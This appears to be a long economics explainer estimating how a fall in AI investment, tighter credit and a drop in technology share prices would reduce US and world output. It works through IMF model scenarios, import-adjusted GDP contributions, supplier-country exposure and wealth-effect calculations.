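The exact match is partly luck. The 2009 simulation covered only the United States and Canada, and the IMF has changed the model since. In the October scenario, spreads also rise by 100 basis points in emerging markets other than China, which produce about two-fifths of world output after adjusting for price differences. That makes the average rise about 70 basis points, and the same arithmetic gives a loss of nearly 0.6 percent. The estimate is too rough to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, but it leaves no obvious part of the loss to attribute to falling share prices.

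The Bank of Finland's result is also similar. Its 2-point rise in the corporate premium lowered euro-area output by just over 1 percent, or about half a percent per point. If the financial layer accounts for the 0.4 percent, the loss in the October scenario is just under 0.6 percent per point. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the Bank of Finland also assumed higher government borrowing costs and no central bank rate cuts for two years, which makes the loss larger, but its shock hit only one region. Still, 0.4 percent looks like an ordinary result for this model, given the spreads the IMF assumed.

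In the Bank of Finland's simulation, most of the output loss comes in the first two years. Inflation responds more slowly and is lowest in the second, third and fourth years, when it is at most a quarter of a percentage point below baseline. Consumption ends up 1 percent lower, but only over the medium term.

Part of the speed comes from the model's assumption of perfect foresight, which means that once a shock begins, everyone knows how long it will last. Companies facing a two-year squeeze can therefore postpone projects until credit is cheap again, which makes investment fall further at first and rebound later. This incentive to wait can be strong. When Carton and colleagues simulated a two-year cut in a tax on companies' cash flow, investment fell by 3.5 percent because companies waited for the higher rate to return, when they could deduct more of the cost. In a real credit squeeze, nobody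 knows when it will end, so some companies would carry on in the hope that it will be over soon, while others would cancel projects altogether.

### What if central banks could not cut rates?

The estimated 0.4 percent loss already accounts for help from central banks. In GIMF, central banks set interest rates based on their inflation forecasts and cut rates when they expect inflation to fall below target. October's combined layer of higher government borrowing costs and tighter credit lowered world inflation by about 0.2 percentage points in 2026, which gives central banks room to cut rates.

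Suppose, for example, that spreads rise by 0.5 percentage points, expected inflation falls by 0.2 points, and the central bank cuts its rate by 2 points for every point that expected inflation falls. The size of the central bank's response is an illustrative assumption, not a setting from GIMF.

| Change, in percentage points | Central bank cuts its rate | Central bank cannot cut |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate spread | +0.5 | +0.5 |
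| Central bank's rate | −0.4 | 0 |
| Expected inflation | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Real cost of borrowing | +0.3 | +0.7 |

The real cost of borrowing is the interest rate minus expected inflation, so it rises when expected inflation falls. If the central bank did not cut its interest rate, the real cost would rise by more than twice as much as it does with the cut. If output responded in proportion, a loss of 0.4 percent would become a loss of about 0.9 percent. If the central bank cut by only 1.5 points for each point that inflation fell, the loss would be about 0.7 percent. Both figures leave out a second round, in which weaker demand lowers inflation further and raises the real cost of borrowing again.

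The IMF has not published a version of the October scenario in which central banks cannot cut interest rates, so it is unknown how much this would change the output loss in GIMF. Indirect evidence suggests the difference could be large. *Fiscal Stimulus to the Rescue?* (Laxton, Muir and colleagues, 2009) used the model to estimate fiscal multipliers, which measure how much output rises for each dollar of government stimulus. The estimates ranged from 0.2 to 2.2, depending on the type of stimulus, how far central banks accommodated it, and whether the model included the financial accelerator. Because all three varied, the range doesn't isolate the effect of monetary policy.

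Central banks may also be unwilling to cut rates because inflation is too high. The other parts of the IMF's downside scenario push inflation up. In 2026, tariffs raise the US policy rate by 20 basis points and higher inflation expectations raise it by another 30. In the full scenario, the Federal Reserve therefore responds to tighter credit partly by raising rates less than it otherwise would. If AI shares fell and credit tightened without the tariffs and the inflation, the Federal Reserve could cut rates.

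Governments also reduce the loss through automatic stabilisers, by an amount that depends on who gets the money. In Carton and colleagues' US simulations, transfers worth 1 percent of output raise output by 0.12 percent if they go to all households, and by 0.48 percent if they go only to those that cannot borrow. Unemployment benefits should therefore raise output more than a general tax rebate. This support adds to public debt, which rises by nearly 2 percent of output in the Bank of Finland's simulation. The October scenario contains no emergency spending or bank rescues, either of which would reduce the loss.

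### How can shares fall in a model without a stock market?

In the published versions of GIMF, households own companies and receive dividends but cannot buy or sell shares, so the model has no share price for economists to lower. The October scenario nevertheless includes a modest fall in US share prices, and the IMF has not explained how it produced the fall.

The economists could have reduced companies' net worth. The 2017 version has a shock that does this, which would make companies riskier and raise the premium they pay. But the shock transfers the lost net worth to households, so the scenario would leave out the fall in household wealth that is the usual reason for worrying about a stock market fall.

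Alternatively, the IMF may have lowered expected profits or raised the return that owners require. Either change would reduce the present value of future dividends, which is the model's closest equivalent to a fall in share prices, and households would spend less. The IMF could also have lowered household spending directly, by an amount estimated outside the model.

These methods would give different losses, and the first risks counting the same damage twice. In the earlier example, a 10 percent fall in net worth raised the premium by about 60 basis points, more than the entire 50 basis point rise in spreads that the IMF assumed for the United States. If the economists lowered share prices this way, some of that 50 basis point rise could result from the fall in shares rather than from an additional shock.

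The IMF's economists have clearly adapted the published model elsewhere. It contains only one-period government bonds, yet the October scenario includes a higher term premium on long-term debt. To calculate the real interest rate, the economists added half of that premium to the one-year rate. They may have made a similar adjustment for shares.

Net worth in GIMF is a poor measure of an AI company's share price. In the model, it is the value of a company's capital minus its debt. Investors in AI companies are mostly paying for profits they expect, so the shares can be worth many times more than the equipment. The shares could fall by a third without changing the price of servers. Lenders might still become more cautious, but the accelerator formula would not include that effect.

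### What the model leaves out

GIMF mainly divides companies by whether their products can be traded abroad. The IMF added AI-specific capital to the model for its upside scenario but not for its downside scenario. In the downside scenario, a chip maker faces the same rise in borrowing costs as a furniture maker in the same region.

In the model, companies in the same sector and region also borrow the same multiple of their net worth. In reality, an unlisted AI firm might have large debts and no profits while a listed software company has plenty of cash. The model replaces both with an average borrower, so it leaves out the risk of losses being concentrated among a few companies and the funds that lent to them.

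In GIMF, companies can default but banks cannot. The loan contracts let banks adjust their interest rates after a shock to the whole economy, so that the surviving companies cover the losses from those that fail. Banks therefore always break even, and they never run short of capital and stop lending, as real banks did in the 2008 financial crisis.

The model also lacks fire sales, in which many owners have to sell similar assets at once and drive the price down. For example, if several AI firms went bankrupt in the same month, their lenders would all try to sell used chips to the same few buyers. The model includes a cost of bankruptcy, but that cost does not rise automatically when many companies fail together.

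The model also simplifies international finance. Only dollar bonds cross borders, so a European pension fund in the model cannot lose money on US shares. Carton and colleagues note that the model has no multinational companies and cannot capture how exchange rates affect balance sheets. For example, an emerging-market company that earns pesos and owes dollars gets into trouble when the peso falls, even if its business is sound.

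Most of these gaps make the estimated loss too small, but at least one makes it too large. Loans in GIMF last one period, so higher spreads soon apply to all of a company's debt. Many real companies have borrowed at fixed rates for several years. They would pay more for new loans, which would still discourage investment, but their profits and net worth would fall more slowly.

The omissions may not matter much in a moderate correction, because banks can absorb small losses and few owners have to sell in a hurry. In a crash, the omissions matter far more, and so does the way the IMF solves the model. Benes and colleagues wrote that the full version of the accelerator was very difficult to solve for large shocks. One solution was to replace its curves with straight lines, but the model then leaves out the stronger reaction of an economy with heavy debts. The IMF has not said which method it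 used in October 2025. If it used straight lines, doubling the shock would exactly double the loss, to 0.8 percent, although the accelerator itself implies that the loss should more than double.

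## How would a cut in AI investment reach the world economy?

A cut in AI investment would first hit builders and equipment makers, and most of the equipment makers are outside the United States. If companies cut US AI investment by 0.5 percent of US output, world output would fall by a little over 0.1 percent, before any effect on share prices or credit. Suppliers abroad, mainly in Asia and Mexico, would bear more than half of that loss. The IMF's October 2025 scenario does not include a separate cut in AI investment, so this loss would come on top of the 0.4 percent.

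### Why an imported server adds nothing to US output

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up spending and subtracting imports:

GDP = *C* + *I* + *G* + *X* − *M*

*C* is household consumption, *I* is investment, *G* is government spending, *X* is exports and *M* is imports. If a US company buys a $3 million server from Mexico, *I* and *M* both rise by $3 million and US GDP does not change. Subtracting *M* only removes foreign production already counted in *I*. Imports do not themselves shrink the US economy, although journalists often write that they do.

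AI investment's contribution to growth depends on how much the investment rises, not on its level. Suppose AI investment equals 2 percent of GDP and grows by half in a year. Before subtracting imports, it adds one percentage point to growth. If companies spend the same amount the following year, it adds nothing, so growth can slow even without a cut in investment.

### How much has AI added to US growth?

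Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US growth in 2025 vary widely. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software made up 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment for the whole year at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year*.

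Estimates of how much AI investment added to US growth differ mostly because some subtract imports and others don't. JPMorgan didn't subtract them, and estimated 1.1 percentage points for the first half of 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga started from a similar figure for the first quarter, just above 1 point, but were left with only 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports. Their net figures for the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points, and consumer spending contributed more than technology in all three quarters.

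The IMF's estimate of 0.3 points for the first three quarters is close to the average of those net figures, which is a little under 0.4. The IMF did not explain its method in the January Update, but it attributed the 0.3 points to a "pickup" in technology spending, so it may have measured only the growth above an earlier trend.

*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, estimates how much the AI investment boom added to GDP growth. According to Peerlabs' *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026), the estimate before subtracting imports was 0.97 percentage points for the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 0.81 points for similar spending in 2000. Gizmodo gives the result as 39 percent of growth in the third quarter alone, but that share probably covers all three quarters, since growth averaged 2.5 percent over the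 period and 0.97 is 39 percent of 2.5.

Shares of growth can also mislead because they depend on how fast the rest of the economy is growing. US growth averaged 1.6 percent in the first half of 2025, which makes JPMorgan's 1.1 points almost 70 percent of the total. In a quarter with 4.3 percent growth, the same 1.1 points would be about 26 percent.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three economists at the Federal Reserve Board, has the most carefully documented method for estimating how much AI investment contributes to US growth in 2026. It adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. By this method, AI investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of the economy's 2.1 percent growth in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).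 The figure was about 1.2 points before subtracting 0.45 points for net computer imports.

The 0.73 is probably too high as a measure of US production. Some imported computers go to households, so Soto and colleagues count only a fraction of computer imports:

*w* = capital goods imports / (capital goods imports + consumer goods imports)

If the country imports $60 billion of capital goods and $40 billion of consumer goods, *w* is 0.6. But that share is for all such imports, and AI servers are almost never consumer goods. The method also leaves out networking equipment, cooling equipment and chips imported separately. It overcounts elsewhere by including all software and power investment, even when it is unrelated to AI.

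By the third quarter of 2026, AI-related imports had caught up with AI-related investment, which put their net contribution to US growth near zero. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US statistics agency for national accounts, first estimated growth at 3.4 percent and raised it to 4.3 percent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn on Econbrowser, found AI-related investment and imports about equal in the revised data.

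Analysts at the firm Euler estimated that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter US GDP growth, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). They linked the surge in imports to a 15 percent tariff on polysilicon products due on 4 December, which gave companies a reason to buy early.

Buying equipment early can distort the net figure. Statisticians count a server from abroad as an import straight away but record it under inventories until a company installs it. Subtracting all imports from investment alone then makes AI's contribution look too small. James Hamilton noted in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that inventories explained most of the difference from the previous quarter. Some of those inventories may well have been AI equipment, though the national accounts do not show how much.

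Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated that technology investment, before subtracting imports, accounted for 50.2 percent of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Investment in computers and software alone accounted for 44 percent.

| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | Contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | First half of 2025 | No | 1.1 points |
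| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | No | 0.97 points |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Yes | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
| IMF | First three quarters of 2025 | Not stated | 0.3 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Partly | 0.73 points |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 50.2 percent of growth |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Yes | About zero |

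The figures net of imports are the better guide to how much a cut would reduce US output, but the figures before subtracting imports are more useful for the world economy, because every server the United States imports is part of another country's output. A boom that adds nothing to US GDP after imports can still add demand worth a full percentage point of US GDP, and a bust would take that demand away from the countries that supply those imports.

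### How much are companies spending?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. That brought their total for the year so far to over $515 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their planned spending for all of 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) also gives the October range.

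| Company | Planned capital spending for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

The October total was slightly below July's because Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion. Microsoft blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, so the cut is better evidence of shortages than of weak demand.

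These totals differ from US AI investment. They include construction abroad and spending on things like warehouses. Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. The totals also leave out other AI firms and can miss data centres that the four companies rent. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That estimate appears in ifeng's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

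### Following a cancelled order

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that installing one rack of 72 advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million. Roughly two-thirds of that, or $3 million, pays for the rack itself. The rest pays for land, the building, electrical systems and cooling.

If a cloud company cancels the project, US builders and electricians lose work on the site, and foreign suppliers lose most of the $3 million in equipment sales. Three Federal Reserve Board economists, Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), report in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* that about 90 percent of US high-tech equipment comes from other countries. At that rate, foreign suppliers lose $2.7 million and US suppliers lose the project's other $1.8 million.

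When a company cuts its AI investment, the US firm that designs the chips, usually Nvidia, loses sales. Its manufacturer in Taiwan makes fewer chips, and memory producers in South Korea receive smaller orders. Two of those producers, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Factories in Taiwan, Mexico or Vietnam have fewer servers to assemble.

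Export figures exaggerate the total loss along this chain. Suppose a US buyer cancels an order for a $2.7 million server rack, which a Mexican factory would have built from $2.2 million of Taiwanese parts. Taiwan's and Mexico's combined exports fall by $4.9 million, but their combined output falls by only $2.7 million. Mexico accounts for $0.5 million of that lost output, even though US customs would have recorded the full $2.7 million as an import from Mexico.

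The US loss may be larger than the import share suggests. Part of the price of an imported server rack pays for Nvidia's design work, which should appear in the national accounts as a US export of services. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the statistics may not capture all of this income. If they don't, official figures assign to foreign production some of the income that American shareholders and engineers would lose if AI investment fell.

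### Which exporters have the most to lose?

Taiwan is the most exposed. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) found in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* that Taiwan's exports of servers, graphics cards and related parts to the United States were worth about 14 percent of its GDP in the second quarter of 2025. If those exports fell by a fifth, the loss would equal nearly 3 percent of GDP. Taiwan's GDP would fall by less, because the exports contain imported parts such as Korean memory chips.

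The IMF's January figures on Asian technology exports run only to September 2025. *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (IMF, 2026) describes AI demand as a lift to countries in the technology supply chain. The boom has since become much larger. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to ifeng. The same report describes weak consumer spending alongside Asia's export boom, which would leave these economies with little domestic demand to offset a fall in exports.

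Higher prices explain part of such gains. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that US prices for computers and related equipment were rising at an annual rate of 13.1 percent. While chips are scarce, a small cut in orders might only shorten the queue or lower prices, leaving factories as busy as before. Exporters would earn less if prices fell, but real GDP, which strips out price changes, would barely move. But if all the large buyers cut their orders at once, there would be nobody in the queue to take their place.

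Estimates of the size of AI trade depend on the definition. De Soyres and colleagues count three customs categories and get about 2 percent of world goods trade. The insurer Allianz Trade includes semiconductors and a wide range of digital equipment and gets 15 percent, with Asia supplying 65 percent of the exports, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. The IMF's definition is also broad. It includes phones and insulated wire, so some of the trade it counts as technology would continue in an AI bust.

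Mexico also appears exposed to a cut. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, the Minneapolis Fed economist Michael Waugh used a language model to sort customs codes and found that AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. Mexico and Taiwan accounted for about half of US trade in these products. Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) reports that compute hardware made up about half of the AI-related imports and that the rest was mostly electrical, networking and cooling equipment. Some of the $1.5 million for the building and its systems would therefore also go abroad.

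US investment cycles also appear to have strong effects on economies that supply technology. Fiori and colleagues used data from 1993 to 2019 to identify periods when new technology made equipment cheaper and companies invested more. In response, output rose more in Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico than in Canada, despite Canada's close trade ties with the United States. A bust caused by disappointment would affect the same factories, though its effects might not mirror those of the booms.

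### A cut worth 0.5 percent of US GDP

If US GDP is about $32 trillion, a cut of 0.5 percent is $160 billion, a little over a fifth of what the four large companies plan to spend in 2026. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The cut lasts a full year and no other buyer takes the equipment.
- Two-thirds of the cut falls on equipment, 90 percent of it imported, and the rest falls on US production. Foreign suppliers therefore bear 60 percent of the loss.
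- The United States produces 26 percent of world output at market exchange rates and 15 percent at purchasing power parity (PPP), the IMF's usual weighting.
- Prices in the supplying countries are about half of US prices, so a dollar of their output counts twice as much at PPP.
- Interest rates, share prices and other spending do not change.

Under this split, the United States loses output worth 0.2 percent of US GDP, and other countries lose output worth 0.3 percent of US GDP, for a total of 0.5 percent. The United States produces about 26 percent of world output at market exchange rates, so the world loses 0.5 × 0.26, or 0.13 percent of its output. This total doesn't depend on where the loss falls, because a dollar of output counts the same in every country at market exchange rates.

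When world output is measured at purchasing power parity (PPP), the size of the loss depends on where production falls. The loss in the United States is 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.03 percent of world output, and the loss in supplier countries is 0.3 × 0.15 × 2, or 0.09 percent.

| Where output falls | Percent of US GDP | Percent of world output, market exchange rates | Percent of world output, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
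| United States | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Foreign suppliers | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Multiplying the whole cut by the US share of world output at PPP would give less than 0.08 percent, because it would treat Taiwanese and Mexican output as American.

The import share is the least certain assumption. In the estimates for individual quarters, imports offset between about 40 percent and all of the investment. The world loss at PPP would be about 0.11 percent if imports offset only 40 percent of the cut, and 0.15 percent if all of the cut fell on foreign suppliers. The split therefore has little effect on the total loss but a large effect on Taiwan's share of it.

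The example leaves out the spending that people cut when they lose income. If each lost dollar of output led to another 50 cents of lost output elsewhere, the world loss would be nearly 0.2 percent. Chinn thinks these knock-on effects may be small for AI equipment, since so little of it has a US-made substitute, but larger for the construction of data centres and power stations.

On the same assumptions, AI investment would have to fall by more than 1.5 percent of US GDP to lower world output by 0.4 percent through lost orders alone. That is over $500 billion, or about 70 percent of the four companies' planned spending for 2026. A crash that deep would probably also affect credit and share prices.

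### Idle chips and workers who have to move

The IMF also named losses that take longer to appear, including equipment that becomes obsolete without being used. GDP does not fall when a company writes off a server, because GDP includes the original purchase and does not deduct the server's later loss of value. The loss to GDP comes later, when the server does not produce the computing services the company bought it to provide.

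Those services could be worth a lot. Carpinelli and colleagues found that cloud companies charged $6.6–10.1 million a year to rent a rack like the one in the cancelled order, and spent about $0.2 million a year running it. At the lower price, a fully used rack earns back its $4.5 million cost in about eight months. They concluded that sales from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment itself.

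But the payback time depends on demand. If the rent halves and customers use the rack only half the time, the rack brings in $1.65 million a year and takes about three years to earn back its cost. By then, newer chips may do the same work for much less. Many large customers also negotiate rents below the advertised ones, so the rent this calculation starts from may be too high.

Owners can limit the waste by moving older chips to less demanding work. Buildings designed for AI are harder to reuse, because few other tenants need their expensive, high-capacity power supply and cooling. If AI disappoints investors because computing becomes too cheap to be profitable, customers may use more of it even as revenue falls. Real output would then fall less than income.

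If data-centre building stopped, workers and capital would eventually find other uses. Some electricians, for example, could wire houses instead. Baker argues that AI projects have drawn construction workers away from other building, and that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Housing investment fell in six of the seven quarters to September 2026.

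Data centre construction workers could not all move to home building at once, and they may live far from where people want new homes. High mortgage rates were also holding housing back. Lower AI spending might bring interest rates down, since many economists blame AI investment for much of the rise in long-term US rates over the past year, though Baker is not convinced. Suppliers abroad have fewer options. A Korean memory plant can make chips for phones and laptops instead of AI servers, but those markets would have to absorb the extra supply, probably at much lower prices.

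## How would a fall in technology shares reach household spending?

When share prices fall, people who own shares gradually spend less, and the businesses that sell to them lose income. If US shares fell by 10 percent and stayed down, American owners would eventually cut their spending by about 0.5 percent of US GDP, or roughly 0.1 percent of world output. A 30 percent fall would lead to a cut about three times as large. In either case, shareholders in other countries would also spend less, adding to the loss.

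A fall in share prices mainly hits American shops, restaurants and house builders, unlike a cut in AI orders, which mainly affects factories in Asia and Mexico. The fall in share prices takes about two years to have its full effect.

### How much less do shareholders spend?

The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) out of stock wealth is the change in yearly spending for each dollar gained or lost on shares. If a household loses $100,000 on its shares and then spends $3,000 a year less, its MPC is 0.03, or 3 cents per dollar. The MPC is small because people can spread a loss over many years.

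The simplest way to estimate it is to compare national spending with national wealth over time. Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), in *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, a note by Federal Reserve Board staff, start from this equation:

*C* = *α*(*Y* − *T*) + *βW* + *T*

*C* is consumer spending, *Y* is income after tax, *T* is government transfers such as benefits, and *W* is household wealth. The equation assumes that households spend all their transfers and a fraction *α* of their other income. The coefficient *β* is the MPC out of wealth.

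This method cannot easily separate the effect of falling share prices from other influences on spending. Share prices often fall because investors expect a recession, so spending may drop soon afterwards even if no shareholder is reacting to the loss. Conversely, if central banks cut interest rates whenever shares fall, they may support spending enough to hide the effect of the losses.

Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, avoided much of this problem by comparing US counties. When the national market rises, a county whose residents own many shares gains more than one whose residents own few, although people in both have the same central bank and hear the same economic news. The economists estimated each county's share wealth from dividends reported on tax returns between 1989 and 2015, plus an estimate for retirement accounts. They then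 checked whether jobs and pay grew faster in the counties that had gained more, after allowing for differences such as their mix of industries.

Jobs and pay grew faster, mainly in businesses with local customers. After a gain in share wealth worth 1 percent of a county's yearly labour income, total pay in shops, restaurants and hotels was about 0.032 percent higher seven quarters later. Employment in factories, farms and mines did not rise. If good economic news had caused both the share gains and the extra jobs, factories should have hired more people too.

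To convert the effect on local pay into an effect on spending, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues divided it by the amount local income rises for each extra dollar of local spending, and by the share of income that goes to workers. These adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an MPC of 3.2 cents a year per dollar of stock wealth. The effect starts in the quarter after shares rise and takes about two years to build up.

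### Why do the estimates disagree?

Other recent estimates for the United States disagree on whether shares or housing have the larger effect. Beach and colleagues found just over 1 cent for shares and 5 cents for housing, while Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) gives 4 cents for shares and 2 cents for housing.

Economists disagree on whether the marginal propensity to consume (MPC) out of wealth is rising or falling. Ma (2025), in Fortune, reported an MPC of 5 cents per dollar of share wealth, up from less than 2 cents in 2010. Beach and colleagues found that the MPC out of all wealth, including houses, fell from 3.3 cents before 2012 to 2.7 cents afterwards.

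They attribute the decline to a change in who owns the wealth. In their estimates, the highest-income fifth of households spend only 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends 7.5 cents. Wealth had shifted towards the high-income households, mostly because share prices rose. In *Stock Market Returns and Consumption*, Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi (2020) found a similar gap in Swedish data. For each dollar their shares gained, people in the poorer half by wealth spent 23 cents, and those in the richest 30 percent spent about 3 cents.

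The county estimate of 3.2 cents is the best starting point, because Chodorow-Reich and colleagues dealt with the two problems with national data. The 1-cent estimate is probably too low to measure how shareholders react, since it also reflects anything the Federal Reserve did to offset their reaction. The county data end in 2015, which would matter more if wealth had since become much more concentrated, but its concentration has been fairly stable, according to Beach and colleagues.

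### Who owns American shares?

The US stock market is far larger relative to the economy than it was in the last technology boom. In the IMF blog post of January 2026, Adrian and Gourinchas put its value at 226 percent of US output, compared with 132 percent in 2001. The same percentage fall in share prices would therefore destroy about 1.7 times as much wealth relative to output.

American households own most of the US stock market. They held $74.0 trillion of shares in June 2026, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026). At the end of 2025 they held just under 60 percent of the $110.2 trillion recorded in the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *All Sectors; Corporate Equities; Asset, Market Value Levels* (2026). Both totals include some foreign shares and stakes in unlisted companies.

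Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, up from about 27 percent in early 2000. The Economist used a narrower measure and got 21 percent, which was also about a quarter higher than at the dot-com peak. The richest 10 percent of households own about 87 percent of the shares that households hold.

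Foreigners own $18 trillion of US shares, according to an Economist article that The Nightly reprinted as *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*. That is about 24 percent of all listed US shares, which were worth $74.7 trillion in the middle of 2025 according to Federal Reserve accounts.

Technology companies account for much of the recent gain. The research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated that households' holdings of the Magnificent 7 grew by $3.8 trillion in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Pantheon calculated that this added 0.3 percentage points to US growth, which implies that households spent about 2.5 cents of each dollar gained.

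*Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, Banque de France, 2026) attributes about half of the 2.1 percent rise in US consumption in 2025 to growing household wealth. That support would fade even if share prices stopped rising without falling.

### A fall of 10 percent, then 30 percent

Multiplying the value of the shares that Americans own by the percentage fall in the market, and then by the marginal propensity to consume (MPC) out of wealth, which is the change in spending for each dollar change in wealth, gives an estimate of the fall in household spending. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), an Atlanta Fed study, uses similar inputs for market falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent and projects cuts in consumption large enough to affect the business cycle.

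Suppose US GDP is $32 trillion and the stock market is worth 226 percent of that, or about $72 trillion. A 10 percent fall in share prices erases $7.2 trillion. Foreigners bear a quarter of the loss, or $1.8 trillion, which leaves $5.4 trillion for American owners. If those owners eventually cut their annual spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar they lose, they spend about $174 billion a year less, or 0.54 percent of US GDP.

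The United States again counts as 26 percent of world output at market exchange rates and 15 percent at PPP, so the cut in American spending equals 0.14 or 0.08 percent of world output, respectively. The table repeats the calculation for a 30 percent fall and for lower and higher MPCs. The calculations hold everything else constant, including interest rates.

| Fall in US shares | MPC | Percent of US GDP | Percent of world output, market exchange rates | Percent of world output, PPP |
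|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 cent | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10 percent | 3.2 cents | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 10 percent | 5 cents | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 30 percent | 1 cent | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 30 percent | 3.2 cents | 1.63 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 30 percent | 5 cents | 2.55 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

The PPP figures are slightly too low, because they treat everything Americans stop buying as American-made.

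The estimate depends less on the starting value of household shareholdings than on the marginal propensity to consume (MPC). Some American-owned shares belong to traditional pension funds and other institutions, not households. If households own only 60 percent of the market, a 10 percent fall lowers their spending by 0.43 percent of GDP. The Federal Reserve's $74.0 trillion figure for household shareholdings gives a reduction of 0.74 percent of GDP, but this assumes that the foreign and unlisted shares in that total also fall by 10 percent.

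A Goldman Sachs estimate is close to the middle of this range. Analytics Insight's *US Households Face Rising Risk as Stock Exposure Hits Record* reports that the bank expected a lasting 10 percent fall in share prices to reduce US growth by 0.5 percentage points.

A fall limited to technology shares would have to be much deeper than a market-wide fall to do the same damage. If technology companies make up a third of the market and other shares hold steady, technology shares have to fall by 30 percent to bring the whole market down by 10 percent.

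### How does this compare with the IMF's 0.4 percent?

A 30 percent fall in US shares lowers world output by 0.42 percent at market exchange rates and by 0.24 percent at PPP weights. The first figure is close to the IMF's 0.4 percent only by coincidence, because the IMF combined a modest fall in US shares with more expensive credit.

The two estimates also cover different periods. The IMF's figure is for 2026, the first year of the shock, whereas 3.2 cents is the spending response after about two years. If households adjust at an even pace over seven quarters, the average cut in spending over the first four quarters is about a third of the final cut. A 10 percent fall would then lower world output by 0.03 to 0.05 percent in the first year, and a 30 percent fall by 0.09 to 0.15 percent.

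If the IMF assumed a market fall of around 10 percent, lower spending by American shareholders would explain no more than about an eighth of the 0.4 percent loss in world output. Most of the rest would have to come from credit, which fits the earlier estimates based on the IMF's model.

The IMF's estimated loss also takes into account interest rate cuts by central banks, while the 3.2 cents does not. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimated that if central banks did nothing, a 20 percent rise in share prices would raise total US pay by at least 1.7 percent after two years, and hours worked by at least 0.7 percent. Halving and reversing those numbers for a 10 percent fall gives a drop of at least 0.85 percent in pay and 0.35 percent in hours. Hours are the better guide to real output, because part of the drop in pay would be lower wages for the same work.

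In practice, the Federal Reserve would probably respond by cutting interest rates. Adrian and Gourinchas wrote that an AI downturn would call for a "speedy reduction in policy rates".

### How do losses spread to other countries?

Foreign owners lose $1.8 trillion in the example of a 10 percent fall. If they also cut their spending by 3.2 cents per dollar lost, spending falls by another $58 billion a year, or about 0.05 percent of world output at market exchange rates. This raises the total effect from 0.14 to 0.19 percent of world output. For a 30 percent fall, the total rises from 0.42 to nearly 0.6 percent.

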